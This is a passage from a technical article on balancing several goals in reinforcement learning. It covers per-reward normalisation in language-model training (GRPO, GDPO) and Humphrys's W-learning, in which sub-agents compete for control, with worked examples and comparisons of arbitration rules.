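| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts, which preserves the distinction in the second row. But it doesn't preserve every distinction. Liu and colleagues give the example of three responses that each have a total reward of 1, two by meeting the first goal and one by meeting the second. GDPO produces non-zero advantages for each reward, but with equal weights they cancel exactly when added.

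Separate normalisation matters more when the rewards have different ranges. In one of their experiments, a model learning to call software tools got a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. If GRPO normalises the summed rewards of four responses, one for each combination of fully right or wrong and well or badly formatted, good format adds only 0.28 to a response's advantage, while correctness adds 1.71. A correct but badly formatted response gets +0.71, so training reinforces the bad format along with the correct answer. GDPO normalises each reward separately, so each goal adds 1.73 and the same response gets an advantage of zero.

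On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged over five runs, GDPO improved modestly on ordinary GRPO, raising tool-calling accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. A variant of GRPO that subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation had 29.3% accuracy, close to ordinary GRPO's, but 0% correct formatting. The model failed completely at formatting even though the total reward included it throughout. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability. Scale may also have contributed, because when all the responses in a group are equally correct, ordinary GRPO enlarges the remaining differences in format, while the variant leaves them small.

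### When changing the weights does little

A designer who notices a neglected goal will probably raise its weight or lower the competing goal's. Liu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Staying within the limit is much easier than answering correctly. With equal weights, the models earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell at first. Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often a 7-billion-parameter model's answers exceeded the limit. Only cutting it to 0.25 clearly made long answers more common.

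Normalisation probably explains part of this. If every response to a hard problem is wrong, only the length reward differs within the group, and any weight on that reward cancels out when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports an extreme case, where agents received a small extra reward at each step for predicting what they would observe next. Performance collapsed to 1% or less at every coefficient tried, over a tenfold range. GDPO applies its weights after normalising, so they don't cancel, but the length reward is still the only one that differs between responses when every answer is wrong.

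Changing the reward so that the model earned the length reward only when its answer was also correct worked better. With GDPO, this change raised accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, from 53.1% to 57.7%, but also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. It also made the effects of changing the weight more predictable. This remedy still uses a single learner, but the designer must know which goal the learner is neglecting and which one it is favoring instead.

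### Rare rewards after normalisation

Normalising each reward within a group of responses makes the rewards comparable only in groups where they vary. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, call a group active for a reward if its responses get different scores on that reward. They show that, under idealised assumptions, every active group contributes the same sum of squared advantages, so a reward's share of the training signal is proportional to the number of groups in which it is active.

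If each response earns a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, a group of G responses is active, meaning it contains both rewards, with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. With four responses per group, 87.5% of groups are active for a goal that succeeds half the time, but only 3.9% are active for one that succeeds 1% of the time. The common goal therefore gets about 22 times as much signal. Increasing the group size to 32 raises the rare goal's share of active groups to 27.5%.

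Zheng and colleagues compensate by multiplying each reward's advantages by the square root of the ratio between the highest activity and its own, which would give the rare goal in this example a weight of √22, or about 4.7. In their tool-calling experiment, the format reward reached 0.8 after 14 or 15 steps, compared with 19 for GDPO and 34 for GRPO, although the final scores were close to GDPO's. The benefit was clearer when they added a third reward, for brief reasoning. Correct formatting in multi-turn conversations then fell from 91.4% to 83.2% under GDPO, but only from 92.8% to 92.3% under the version of their method that strengthens positive and negative advantages equally.

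Amplifying a rare signal can hurt performance on other goals. On the mathematics problems, the length reward became rare because the model had nearly mastered it, and the method boosted it just as it would a goal the model had barely started to learn. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the same version cut overlong answers from 6.8% to 1.1% but lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 56.0%.

*TRiMS* (2026), which trains models to reason briefly, describes the opposite problem, where a rare success affects training too much. If one response in 16 succeeds, its advantage is almost four times that of a success in a group where half succeed, so one lucky response can cause a large and unreliable update. TRiMS therefore divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's, which weakens the signal from groups with few successes. Learning a rare goal faster can thus make training less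 stable.

### Many tasks in one model

Similar problems arise when each prompt has only one reward but the prompts belong to different tasks. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained models on programming, number puzzles, mathematics and financial questions, sampling each task equally often. They measured each task's gradient, the parameter change computed from its data. The squared gradient for programming was up to 15 times that for mathematics. In a second mixture, the squared gradient for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times that for harder mathematics.

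Programming had large gradients but improved among the least, so large gradients did not mean more learning. When Wu and colleagues sampled tasks with large gradients more often, a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy fell from 62.0% to 60.5% on the first mixture and from 69.7% to 66.0% on the second. Differences in advantage did not explain the imbalance, so normalising rewards would probably not remove it, though they did not test a correction. Because the tasks with small gradients still improved, the results are better evidence of uneven influence on the shared parameters than of a neglected task.

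In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence of neglect. They chose mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 128 attempts, and trained the model either on these alone or on a mixture of these and easier problems. When the easier problems were ones the model already solved about 30% of the time, it improved faster on the hard problems at first, but levelled off below the level reached by training on hard problems alone. In a smaller test with one hard and one easy problem, the easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one when the two were unrelated, and interfered less when they were closely related. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference.

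An average can hide such losses. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that reinforcement learning raised models' average accuracy on a single attempt while narrowing the set of problems they could solve when given many attempts. Learning to solve some problems had made correct solutions to others less likely.

### Can better training replace sub-agents?

One reply to Humphrys is that his networks were small, and that a larger one could represent rare situations separately. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (Nauman, Cygan and colleagues, 2025) provides good support for this in Q-value networks, the kind of learner he was criticising. Across benchmarks totalling 283 robot-control and video-game tasks, networks trained on many tasks at once matched or beat networks trained on one task each. Gradients from different tasks conflicted less often as the networks grew. In tests on nine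 tasks with a simulated humanoid, the larger network accounted for about 62% of the improvement.

Making the network larger was not enough by itself, because ordinary designs got worse as they grew. Nauman and colleagues also divided each task's rewards by the highest return so far and used a training loss that is less sensitive to scale. Unlike the house robot, their network was given the identity of each task and received the same amount of experience on every task within a benchmark. The tests therefore show that a large network can hold many goals without much interference, but not that it will learn one that comes up in 1% of its experience.

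Rebalanced sampling addresses that gap by showing the learner rare cases more often. It needs a network that can tell the cases apart. With the single shared number from the doorway example, an equal mixture of smoke and no smoke gives an estimate of +2.45, and the robot turns aside every time. Rebalancing also needs a reliable measure of which goal is failing. GRPO's advantages are all zero whether every response fails or every response succeeds, so *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) uses the actual rewards to shift training towards the worst task. In its strictest form, nearly all the weight quickly moved to that task, so a designer who wants to protect every goal has to limit the shift.

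Training a separate specialist for each goal avoids interference as long as they stay separate. But developers often want to end up with a single model, and *Open-MOPD* (2026) found that imbalances between subjects return when specialists jointly train one model, partly because some subjects produce longer responses and so more training data. Humphrys's design keeps the learners separate permanently and combines only their proposed actions.

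Per-reward normalisation has the best direct evidence in language models, but it also changes the objective. Dividing a reward by its spread removes any priority that its scale was meant to express, so the designer has to restore that priority with explicit weights. The method also requires separate rewards during training. The experiments therefore support keeping goals separate during learning, which either a single policy or a collection of sub-agents can do. Most of the language models tested had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so the results give little evidence about how much interference remains in the largest models.

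None of this helps if the learner never achieves the goal. Normalisation then has no differences in reward to enlarge, and a sub-agent devoted to the goal would receive no reward either. Qu and colleagues found that encouraging the model to make more random choices did not help with their hard problems, but giving it the start of a worked solution, written by a human for example, and letting it continue did. The model began to earn rewards on the assisted versions, and some of what it learned carried over to the same problems without assistance. The share of hard problems it solved within eight attempts was about 13% higher than in the runs that mixed in easy problems.

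## How does W-learning let sub-agents compete for control?

Separate Q-values prevent learning for one goal from overwriting learning for another, but they don't determine which sub-agent controls the robot. Ideally, control would go to the sub-agent that would lose the most without it. No sub-agent can calculate its loss alone, because the loss depends on what the others would do with control, so in W-learning each sub-agent measures it. When another sub-agent wins control, the loser compares the value it expected from its own action with the value it got. It uses the difference as its strength in the competition for control the next time the robot is in that state.

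### One step of the algorithm

Suppose the robot has n sub-agents. Sub-agent i has its own rewards, its own Q-values Qᵢ, and a W-value Wᵢ(x) for each state x. Every step goes as follows:

1. The robot observes the state x.
2. Each sub-agent i proposes aᵢ, the action with its highest Q-value, and sends Wᵢ(x) with it.
3. The arbitrator executes the proposal with the highest W-value. The winner is sub-agent k.
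4. The robot arrives in a new state y, and each sub-agent computes its own reward rᵢ.
5. Every sub-agent except k corrects its W-value:

Wᵢ(x) ← (1 − α)·Wᵢ(x) + α·[Qᵢ(x,aᵢ) − (rᵢ + γ·max Qᵢ(y,b))]

The square bracket is a single measurement of loss. Its first term is the value the sub-agent predicted for its own action. The round bracket is the value it got instead, calculated as in Q-learning. If α takes the values 1, ½, ⅓ and so on over successive updates, the W-value is the average of all the losses measured so far.

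Suppose a fire is one step north of the house robot and dirt is three steps east. The sub-agents can sense distance, each receives 1 for reaching its target, γ is 0.6, and we ignore any rewards after the first. The fire sub-agent values going north at 1. The dirt sub-agent values going east at 0.6² = 0.36. Both W-values start at zero, and the dirt sub-agent happens to win.

The robot moves east. The fire is now diagonally adjacent, so it is still one step away, and the fire sub-agent has received 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 instead of 1. Its W-value becomes 0.4. The next time the robot is in this state, the fire sub-agent wins and the robot goes north. The dirt is still three steps away, so the dirt sub-agent loses 0.36 − 0.6 × 0.36 = 0.144, which is less than 0.4, so the fire sub-agent keeps control of the state.

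A sub-agent updates its W-value using the old and new states, its own proposal, its own reward and whether it won. It does not need the winner's identity or the action the robot took. In *W-learning (Minimize the Worst Unhappiness)*, Humphrys considers the alternative of learning a Q-value for every unfamiliar action a rival might take, which would require new table entries whenever a different rival took over. W-learning stores one number per state, which gradually moves towards the new loss when the winner changes.

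A sub-agent's estimated losses are unreliable until its Q-values are roughly right. *W-learning* (Humphrys, 1995), the report that introduced the algorithm, therefore multiplies each correction to W by (1 − α_Q)^ω, where α_Q is the current learning rate for the Q-value of the proposed action. This factor rises from 0 to 1 as the sub-agent gains experience, and a larger ω delays the rise. If the designer later adds or removes a sub-agent, the others can keep their Q-values and relearn only their W-values. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimisation in Autonomous Systems* (2024) describes a neural-network version called Deep W-Networks. Each goal has one network for Q-values and another for W-values, and here too the W-values are learned later, because the W-networks start training after a delay.

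### Why the winner's W-value stays fixed

Humphrys first considered two simpler rules. If every losing sub-agent raised its W-value until it won, the W-values would climb without limit. If the winner lowered its W-value, it would soon lose the state, and control would pass back and forth forever.

Applying the W-learning update to the winner would cause the second problem. The winner gets the action it proposed, so its average loss is zero and its W-value would fall towards zero. In the example, the fire sub-agent's W-value would fall from 0.4 to below the dirt sub-agent's 0.144. The fire sub-agent would then lose control, measure a loss of 0.4 again and retake the lead. Leaving the winner's W-value unchanged prevents this cycle and lets the competition end.

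However, a winner whose W-value is too high by mistake will never correct it. Random positive starting values could therefore leave a sub-agent in permanent control of a state where it had nothing to lose. To avoid this, W-learning starts W-values at or below zero. Losses are normally positive, so any sub-agent that loses something will overtake a leader whose W-value is zero or less. The exact starting value doesn't matter, because the first update, with α = 1, replaces it.

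Bad luck can have the same effect. Suppose one sub-agent loses 1 point in a tenth of its visits to a state and nothing in the rest, for an average loss of 0.1, while a rival always loses 0.5. If the first sub-agent's initial measurement is 1, it takes the lead with a W-value of 1 and stops updating. The rival's W-value settles at 0.5, so the rival never wins, although its average loss is five times as large.

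The remedy is to choose early winners partly at random. The arbitrator picks sub-agent i with a probability proportional to e^(Wᵢ(x)/T), where T, the temperature, starts high and gradually falls. At first all the sub-agents win about equally often, but once the temperature is low, the one with the highest W-value nearly always wins. This lets each sub-agent measure its loss many times before any can take permanent control. After twenty measurements, the unlucky sub-agent's average would almost certainly be below 0.5. With this method, the W-values can start at any value.

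### Two reasons not to compete

A sub-agent can have a low W-value because the state hardly matters to it. When no predator is in sight, for example, a predator-avoiding sub-agent's expected reward is about the same whatever the animal does. A sub-agent can also have a low W-value in a state that matters a great deal to it, if another sub-agent is already doing something that serves the first one's goal.

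Simpler measures of strength capture only the first reason. For example, a designer could set W to the difference between a sub-agent's best and worst Q-values. A fire sub-agent would then compete hard whenever the robot was near a fire, even if the dirt sub-agent was about to drive the robot onto the burning square. Under W-learning, the fire sub-agent would measure no loss and leave the state to the dirt sub-agent. It would start to measure losses and compete again if the dirt sub-agent stopped going that way.

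Something similar happened in a larger version of the house robot with eight sub-agents. One was rewarded for identifying people and another for keeping strangers in view. Both gained when the robot approached an unidentified person, since that person might be a stranger. Humphrys found that the identification sub-agent had negative W-values for seven of the eight directions where such a person could appear, and left those states to the stranger sub-agent. In the eighth direction the roles were reversed, a division of labour that nobody had programmed. Likewise, if three of five sub-agents favour the same action, they don't need to pool their strengths, because two can drop out once the third is winning.

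### Food, nest and predator in Ant World

Humphrys first tested W-learning in Ant World, a simulated 10-by-10 grid whose opposite edges join up. An ant has to find food, carry it to the nest one piece at a time, and avoid a predator that moves at random. Each run lasts 50 steps and starts with four pieces of food. The ant can sense the direction of the nest from anywhere, but food and the predator only within about three squares.

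The ant has three sub-agents. An automated search set the sizes of their rewards, and the table shows their W-values in the ant that was best at finding food.

| Sub-agent | What it senses | States | What it receives a reward for | W-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Whether the ant is carrying food; direction of nearest food | 20 | Picking up food | 0.084 to 0.195 when not carrying; −0.098 to −0.008 when carrying |
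| Nest | Direction of the nest | 9 | Arriving at the nest | About 0 to 0.083 |
| Predator | Direction of nearest predator | 10 | Losing sight of a predator | −0.008 to 0.037 |

When the ant isn't carrying anything, the food sub-agent wins almost every state. It makes the ant wander until food comes into view and then go to it. Once the ant picks up the food, the food sub-agent's W-values drop below zero and the nest sub-agent usually takes over. When the ant drops the food at the nest, the food sub-agent takes control again. The ant forages like the animal with the Food and Hide sub-agents, but its sub-agents have learned their own strengths.

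A negative W-value means that the sub-agent does better when it loses. When the ant is carrying food, the food sub-agent can't earn another reward until the ant has visited the nest, but it can't sense where the nest is. The nest sub-agent can, so its actions are better for the food sub-agent than the food sub-agent's own. A designer could have let the food sub-agent sense the nest's direction too, but it would then have had 180 states to learn, compared with 29 for the two sub-agents combined. A W-value can also be negative by chance if the sub-agent has measured its loss only a few times.

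The nest sub-agent's W-values were unexpectedly higher when the nest was in a diagonal direction (0.041 to 0.083) than when it was straight ahead, behind or to one side (at most 0.012). Humphrys had rounded all in-between angles to the nearest non-diagonal direction. A diagonal reading was therefore exact, and the ant could follow it straight to the nest, while other readings might require a change of course. As a result, the nest sub-agent beat the predator sub-agent on every diagonal but only sometimes in other directions. A W-value thus reflects how reliably a sub-agent can earn a reward when it has control, as well as the size of that reward.

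This ant brought home 3.65 pieces of food per run and met a predator 0.41 times. A simple program that Humphrys wrote by hand, which ignored predators, brought home 3.52 pieces and met a predator 0.49 times. When he penalised encounters more heavily, the search gave the predator sub-agent a much larger reward. Its share of the 1,800 combined states rose from 16% to 49%, and encounters fell to 0.015 per run, with 2.99 pieces of food. A cautious hand-written program collected the same amount of food with 0.006 encounters. Ant World therefore shows that W-learning can coordinate sub-agents about as well as a sensible hand-written program, but it did not include a single learner trained on a global reward for comparison.

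The share of states a sub-agent wins is only a rough guide to its influence. A weak sub-agent can win many states because a stronger one would lose nothing from its action there.

### The loss matrix and why the competition ends

When all the sub-agents choose from the same set of actions, we can calculate their losses instead of measuring them. If sub-agent k controls the robot in state x, sub-agent i loses:

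d(k,i) = Qᵢ(x,aᵢ) − Qᵢ(x,aₖ)

These numbers form an n by n matrix, where the entry in row i and column k is the loss to sub-agent i when sub-agent k leads. The diagonal is zero because a sub-agent loses nothing when the robot takes the action that sub-agent prefers.

We can think of W-learning as a walk through this matrix. It starts with some leader whose W-value is zero. Every other sub-agent sets its W-value to its loss under that leader. If the highest of these W-values is greater than the leader's, the sub-agent with that value becomes the new leader. It keeps its W-value while the others measure their losses again under its lead. The walk stops when no other sub-agent has a higher W-value than the leader.

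The walk must end. Each new leader takes over with the largest loss in the previous leader's column, and this loss must be larger than the one before. Since each column has only one largest loss, no column can cause a change of leader twice. With n columns, there can be at most n changes. The winner's W-value is at least as large as any loss it causes.

Actual W-learning has to estimate these losses from noisy experience, so this argument does not fully prove that it converges. The 1995 report gives a "sketch proof" for a finite Markov world in which no two losses are exactly equal. The proof allows up to n² changes of leader, because any sub-agent whose loss exceeds the leader's W-value might overtake first, not just the one losing most. Ties are rarely a problem when losses are real numbers, but the Markov assumption is more doubtful for sub-agents that sense only part of the world.

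Humphrys describes the outcome as a "fair" resolution of competition, because the likely winner is the sub-agent that would lose the most by not winning. But the walk checks only the leaders it passes through, so the result can depend on where the walk starts. Humphrys's *Minimize the Worst Unhappiness (revisited)* gives an example with four sub-agents, each preferring the action with its own number. The table shows their Q-values, with the losses in brackets.

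| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent 1 | 1 (0) | 0 (1) | 0.7 (0.3) | 0.99 (0.01) |
| Sub-agent 2 | 0 (1) | 1 (0) | 0.7 (0.3) | 0.99 (0.01) |
| Sub-agent 3 | 0.5 (0.5) | 0.5 (0.5) | 1 (0) | 0.5 (0.5) |
| Sub-agent 4 | 0.7 (0.3) | 0.7 (0.3) | 0.7 (0.3) | 1 (0) |

- If sub-agent 4 leads first, sub-agents 1 and 2 lose only 0.01 each, but sub-agent 3 loses 0.5 and takes over. The other three now lose 0.3 each. None of them exceeds 0.5, so sub-agent 3 wins.
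- If sub-agent 1 leads first, sub-agent 2 loses 1 and takes over. Sub-agent 1 now also loses 1, but this only equals the leader's W-value, so sub-agent 2 wins.

The worst loss is 0.3 in the first case and 1 in the second. By symmetry, sub-agent 1 wins if sub-agent 2 leads first. Even starting with sub-agent 3 doesn't guarantee the better outcome, because its W-value is then zero, the other three tie at 0.3, and the walk ends with a loss of 1 if sub-agent 1 or 2 takes over. If we choose the starting leader at random and break ties at random, the walk reaches action 3 only a third of the time. A rule based on the whole matrix could choose action 3 every time.

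The first case also shows that W-learning ignores how many sub-agents an action hurts. Sub-agent 3 wins with a loss of 0.5, although its action causes the others a total loss of 0.9. A single goal can therefore prevail over a majority. Which goal benefits depends on the walk, and sub-agent 1 or 2 can just as easily end up losing everything. Picking early winners at random makes the better outcome more likely, because the sub-agents then experience more than one leader before the competition settles.

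### Settling the competition in one step

If the sub-agents share a set of actions, they don't need to learn W-values at all. They can go through the whole walk each time the robot reaches a state, before it moves. This is Negotiated W-learning:

```
observe state x
k := a random sub-agent
W[k] := 0
loop:
    for every sub-agent i other than k:
        W[i] := Q_i(x, a_i) - Q_i(x, a_k)
    j := the sub-agent other than k with the highest W
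    if W[j] > W[k]:
        k := j, and repeat the loop
    else:
        execute a_k and stop
```

Sub-agent i can do this subtraction only if it has a Q-value for the leader's action. If the leader proposed turning a camera and sub-agent i had learned only about moving the wheels, it would have no Q-value for turning the camera and would have to measure its loss as in ordinary W-learning. The house robot did not have this problem because all its sub-agents choose from the same nine moves.

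With n sub-agents, the negotiation takes one round if no sub-agent loses anything under the first leader, and at most n + 1 rounds. It reaches this maximum when every sub-agent leads in turn and the first one then wins with a W-value above zero. With eight sub-agents the limit is nine rounds, but Humphrys found an average of 2.3 over about 40,000 steps. Two rounds were enough in 68% of steps and three in another 30%, and no negotiation took more than five.

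Negotiated W-learning can make a robot undo its own progress because it draws a new starting leader every time, whereas ordinary W-learning settles on one winner for each state. In the four-agent example, the robot could take action 1 on one visit to a state and action 2 on the next, and these might be moves in opposite directions. Storing the winner for every state would prevent this, but it would use the memory that negotiation saves.

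### What a partial view of the state hides

Negotiation also gives an accurate comparison when each sub-agent senses only its own part of the world. The fire sub-agent doesn't need to sense dirt, because the proposed action contains everything it needs to know about the dirt sub-agent's plan. A stored W-value doesn't contain this information. In *W-learning with full space*, Humphrys gives the example of a fire sub-agent that senses smoke in one direction. It loses nothing from the dirt sub-agent's move if the dirt lies the same way, but loses a lot if the dirt lies the opposite way. The fire sub-agent can't tell these situations apart, so it competes with the same strength in both.

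The sub-agent's W-value is its average loss, weighted by how often each situation occurs. If it loses 0.8 when the dirt is the other way and nothing otherwise, and the two situations are equally common, its W-value will be 0.4. It will then lose to a rival with a W-value of 0.5 even when it has 0.8 at stake, and beat a rival with 0.3 even when it has nothing at stake. If the 0.8 loss occurs in only one visit out of twenty, its W-value will be just 0.04. The single learner made the same error at the doorway, where it used one number for both smoke and no smoke. Separate sub-agents keep a rare goal from being lost in a sum of rewards, but averaging their losses can still hide a rare conflict.

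Giving every sub-agent a W-value for each full state removes this averaging, but it requires far more memory. With eight sub-agents, the house robot must store 1,600 numbers if both Q-values and W-values use partial states, but about 9.6 million if the W-values use full states. Humphrys used neural networks for the full-state W-values, which brought back the problems of shared parameters. In particular, a network can't easily keep the winner's W-value fixed, because corrections for other states keep changing it.

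Humphrys worked around this by letting randomly chosen winners control the robot for 30,000 steps, then training each network on the recorded losses ten times. But each W-value became an average over all possible rivals, including ones that would never win control in that state. A sub-agent could therefore compete strongly because of a rival that posed no real threat. Humphrys thought lowering the temperature gradually would probably have worked better.

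Partial states make the robot easy to extend. A designer can add a new sensor along with a sub-agent that uses it, and the existing sub-agents don't need access to the new readings. They measure different losses and adjust their W-values.

### Near goals and last chances

An arbitrator that can change the winner at every step risks dithering. Minsky's example is a hungry and thirsty animal with food to the north and water to the south. It walks north, eats until it is slightly less hungry than thirsty, then sets off south but becomes hungry again before it arrives.

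Humphrys argues that W-learning avoids this because discounting makes W-values rise as a goal comes near. Suppose food and water are each worth 1, γ is 0.6, and food is two steps north of the animal while water is four steps south. A step south would use up time and put the food one step further away, so the food sub-agent would lose 0.6 − 0.6³ = 0.38. If the animal stepped north, the water sub-agent would lose only 0.6³ − 0.6⁵ = 0.14, so the animal goes north. The food sub-agent's W-value then rises to 0.64 and the water sub-agent's falls to 0.08, so with each step the animal becomes less likely to turn back.

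Suppose that after the first meal, more food is one step away but eating it is worth only 0.5. The food sub-agent would still lose 0.32 if the animal turned south, while the water sub-agent would lose less than 0.1 if the animal stayed to eat, because the water is far away. The animal therefore keeps eating, even though drinking is now worth twice as much. If water were also one step away, the water sub-agent would have more to lose, 0.64, so it would win and the animal would drink first. W-learning can therefore support both persistence and opportunism without a timer.

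This depends on what the sub-agents can sense. If a sensor gives the direction of food but not its distance, the food sub-agent has the same W-value one step away as it does three steps away. A designer can instead leave the winner in control for a fixed number of steps, as *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (2026) does in its tests of deep W-learning. Humphrys preferred to let only the state determine when control changes, because a designer can then trace each change to the robot's sensor readings.

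A low-priority goal can take control in a similar way. Humphrys considers an animal that feeds most of the time but occasionally needs to clean itself. Suppose eating is worth 5 when the animal is very hungry, 3 when it is hungry and 1 when it is not, while cleaning is worth 2 when it is very dirty and 0.5 when it is slightly dirty. If food is within reach, either sub-agent loses 40% of its reward by waiting one step. The food sub-agent's W-values are therefore 2, 1.2 and 0.4, and the cleaning sub-agent's are 0.8 and 0.2. The animal cleans itself only when it is very dirty and not hungry. The cleaning sub-agent takes control because eating has reduced the animal's hunger, not because the sub-agent has waited a long time.

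The effect is stronger if waiting would destroy the opportunity. Suppose the house robot is next to both dirt worth 1 and a small fire worth 0.5, with γ = 0.6. If both can wait, the dirt sub-agent would lose 0.4 from a one-step delay and the fire sub-agent would lose 0.2, so the robot picks up the dirt first. But if the fire is about to spread beyond the robot's control, the fire sub-agent would lose the full 0.5, so it wins for one step and the robot picks up the dirt afterwards. A sub-agent's W-value is 2.5 times as high when it would lose the opportunity as when it would be delayed by one step. With γ = 0.9, it is ten times as high. A single learner with accurate values would also put out the fire first, since that order is worth 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 and picking up the dirt first is worth only 1. The advantage of W-learning is that the fire sub-agent can learn how urgent the fire is from its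 own small problem.

However, a sub-agent has to miss a last chance before it can measure how much it loses by missing it. The robot can let a simulated house burn down many times while its W-values settle, but for a real house, a designer would need to learn the W-values in simulation first or use Negotiated W-learning, which can calculate the loss in advance if the Q-values are already accurate.

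A goal that never becomes urgent may also never gain control. Humphrys assumes that goals generally become less pressing once the robot has served them for a while, or that neglected goals become more pressing, and he considers this a weak assumption. It holds for hunger and dirt, but not for goals that keep giving the same high reward indefinitely, such as play in Pitis's example, where the play sub-agent would win every day. If a sub-agent loses the same small amount at every step, its W-value doesn't grow, however long it has gone without control.

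## Which rule for choosing an action protects a minority goal?

If the sub-agents share a set of actions, as in the house robot, the arbitrator can replace W-learning's competition with a formula that uses every sub-agent's Q-value for every action. Humphrys identifies four sensible formulas that need no global reward. As before, aᵢ is the action that sub-agent i prefers, and Qᵢ(x,aᵢ) − Qᵢ(x,a) is its loss from action a.

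| Rule | The robot takes the action a with | Original name |
|---|---|---|
| Highest single value | the largest maxᵢ Qᵢ(x,a) | Maximize the Best Happiness |
| Highest total | the largest Σᵢ Qᵢ(x,a) | Maximize Collective Happiness |
| Smallest worst loss | the smallest maxᵢ [Qᵢ(x,aᵢ) − Qᵢ(x,a)] | Minimize the Worst Unhappiness |
| Smallest total loss | the smallest Σᵢ [Qᵢ(x,aᵢ) − Qᵢ(x,a)] | Minimize Collective Unhappiness |

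Minimizing total loss always gives the same action as maximizing total value. The total loss from action a is Σᵢ Qᵢ(x,aᵢ) − Σᵢ Qᵢ(x,a), and the first sum doesn't depend on a, so the loss is smallest when the second sum, the total value, is largest.

They differ only when the sub-agents don't share actions and have to measure their losses afterwards. In Collective W-learning, each sub-agent stores the total loss it causes the others when it leads, and the sub-agent with the lowest total wins. Every sub-agent has to lead for a while before these totals are meaningful. The totals also have to be based on the full state, because averaging over partial states distorts them even more than it distorts ordinary W-values.

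### Six against one

Humphrys's main argument against totals is a table with seven sub-agents.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Each of sub-agents 2 to 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Total value | 28 | 30 |
| Total loss | 12 | 10 |
| Worst loss | 2 | 10 |

The highest-total rule selects action 2 and leaves sub-agent 1 with nothing. The smallest-worst-loss rule selects action 1, because then no sub-agent loses more than 2. The highest-single-value rule also selects action 1, since 10 is the largest number in the table.

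Action 2 is worth zero to sub-agent 1 because the robot can't go back and take action 1 afterwards. If the robot could take action 2, spend another step returning and then take action 1, action 2 would be worth 0.6² × 10 = 3.6 to sub-agent 1.

Humphrys suggests that abandoning sub-agent 1 may be a mistake even for a designer who cares only about the total, because an abandoned sub-agent can't contribute rewards later. But if the Q-values are accurate, the gap between 10 and 0 already includes those rewards. His argument works only if the Q-values understate future rewards. They may well do so with γ = 0.6, since a reward ten steps away counts for only 0.6% of its size.

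A better reason to distrust the total is that it depends on how many other sub-agents the designer built. With four opponents instead of six, the totals would be 22 and 20, and sub-agent 1's preferred action would be chosen. Replacing one cleaning sub-agent with three identical copies would triple the influence of cleaning, even if the designer didn't intend that. Copies don't change the worst loss. The drawback of using the worst loss is that it also doesn't reflect how many distinct sub-agents lose, so a thousand sub-agents losing 9.9 each would not outweigh one losing 10.

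Humphrys credits Tony Prescott with a rule that falls between the two. It scores an action as the winner's value minus the losses the winner causes the others. In the seven-agent table, action 1 scores 10 − 12 = −2 and action 2 scores 5 − 10 = −5, so sub-agent 1 wins. With two more opponents, action 1 scores 10 − 16 = −6 and sub-agent 1 loses, so the rule only raises the number of opponents needed to defeat a minority.

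### A small diversion

The highest-single-value rule did well in the first table because the minority goal had the largest value, but it does badly when a sub-agent with a slightly smaller value needs a small concession.

| | State x, action 1 | State x, action 2 | State y, action 1 | State y, action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Sub-agent 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1 |

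The highest value in state x is the one sub-agent 1 gives action 1, so the robot takes that action and sub-agent 2 gets nothing. Switching to action 2 would lower sub-agent 1's value by only 0.1 and raise sub-agent 2's by 0.9. The robot misses this chance for opportunism, but it would take action 2 under either the total rule or the smallest-worst-loss rule.

If state x were the only state, a designer could get action 2 by multiplying sub-agent 2's rewards by more than 1.1/0.9 = 1.22, which would raise its 0.9 above 1.1. But in state y the roles are reversed and sub-agent 2 should give way, which requires a multiplier below 0.9/1.1 = 0.82. No multiplier satisfies both conditions, because the same multiplier applies in every state. The smallest-worst-loss rule takes action 2 in both states for any multiplier between 1/9 and 9, so it needs only roughly comparable rewards.

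We can't use the same table to choose between the total and the worst loss. When two sub-agents disagree and only their two preferred actions are available, each action hurts just one of them, so the action's total loss equals its worst loss.

Another weakness of the highest-single-value rule is that it counts rewards a sub-agent would receive anyway. For example, the house robot's family sub-agent earns its reward at every step when the robot is out of the family's way. With a reward of 1, its Q-values are close to 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 almost everywhere, while a fire sub-agent next to a single fire has a Q-value of about 1. The family sub-agent would beat the fire sub-agent even when no family member is in the house. Its loss is then about zero, so the loss rules would ignore it. This probably explains why the best house robot that Humphrys found for the highest-single-value rule had a family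 reward of only 0.08, compared with 0.74 for the best robot using Negotiated W-learning.

### When the total is right

Humphrys also gives a case against his own preferred rule.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Sub-agent 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Sub-agent 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sub-agent 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.98 |
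| Worst loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

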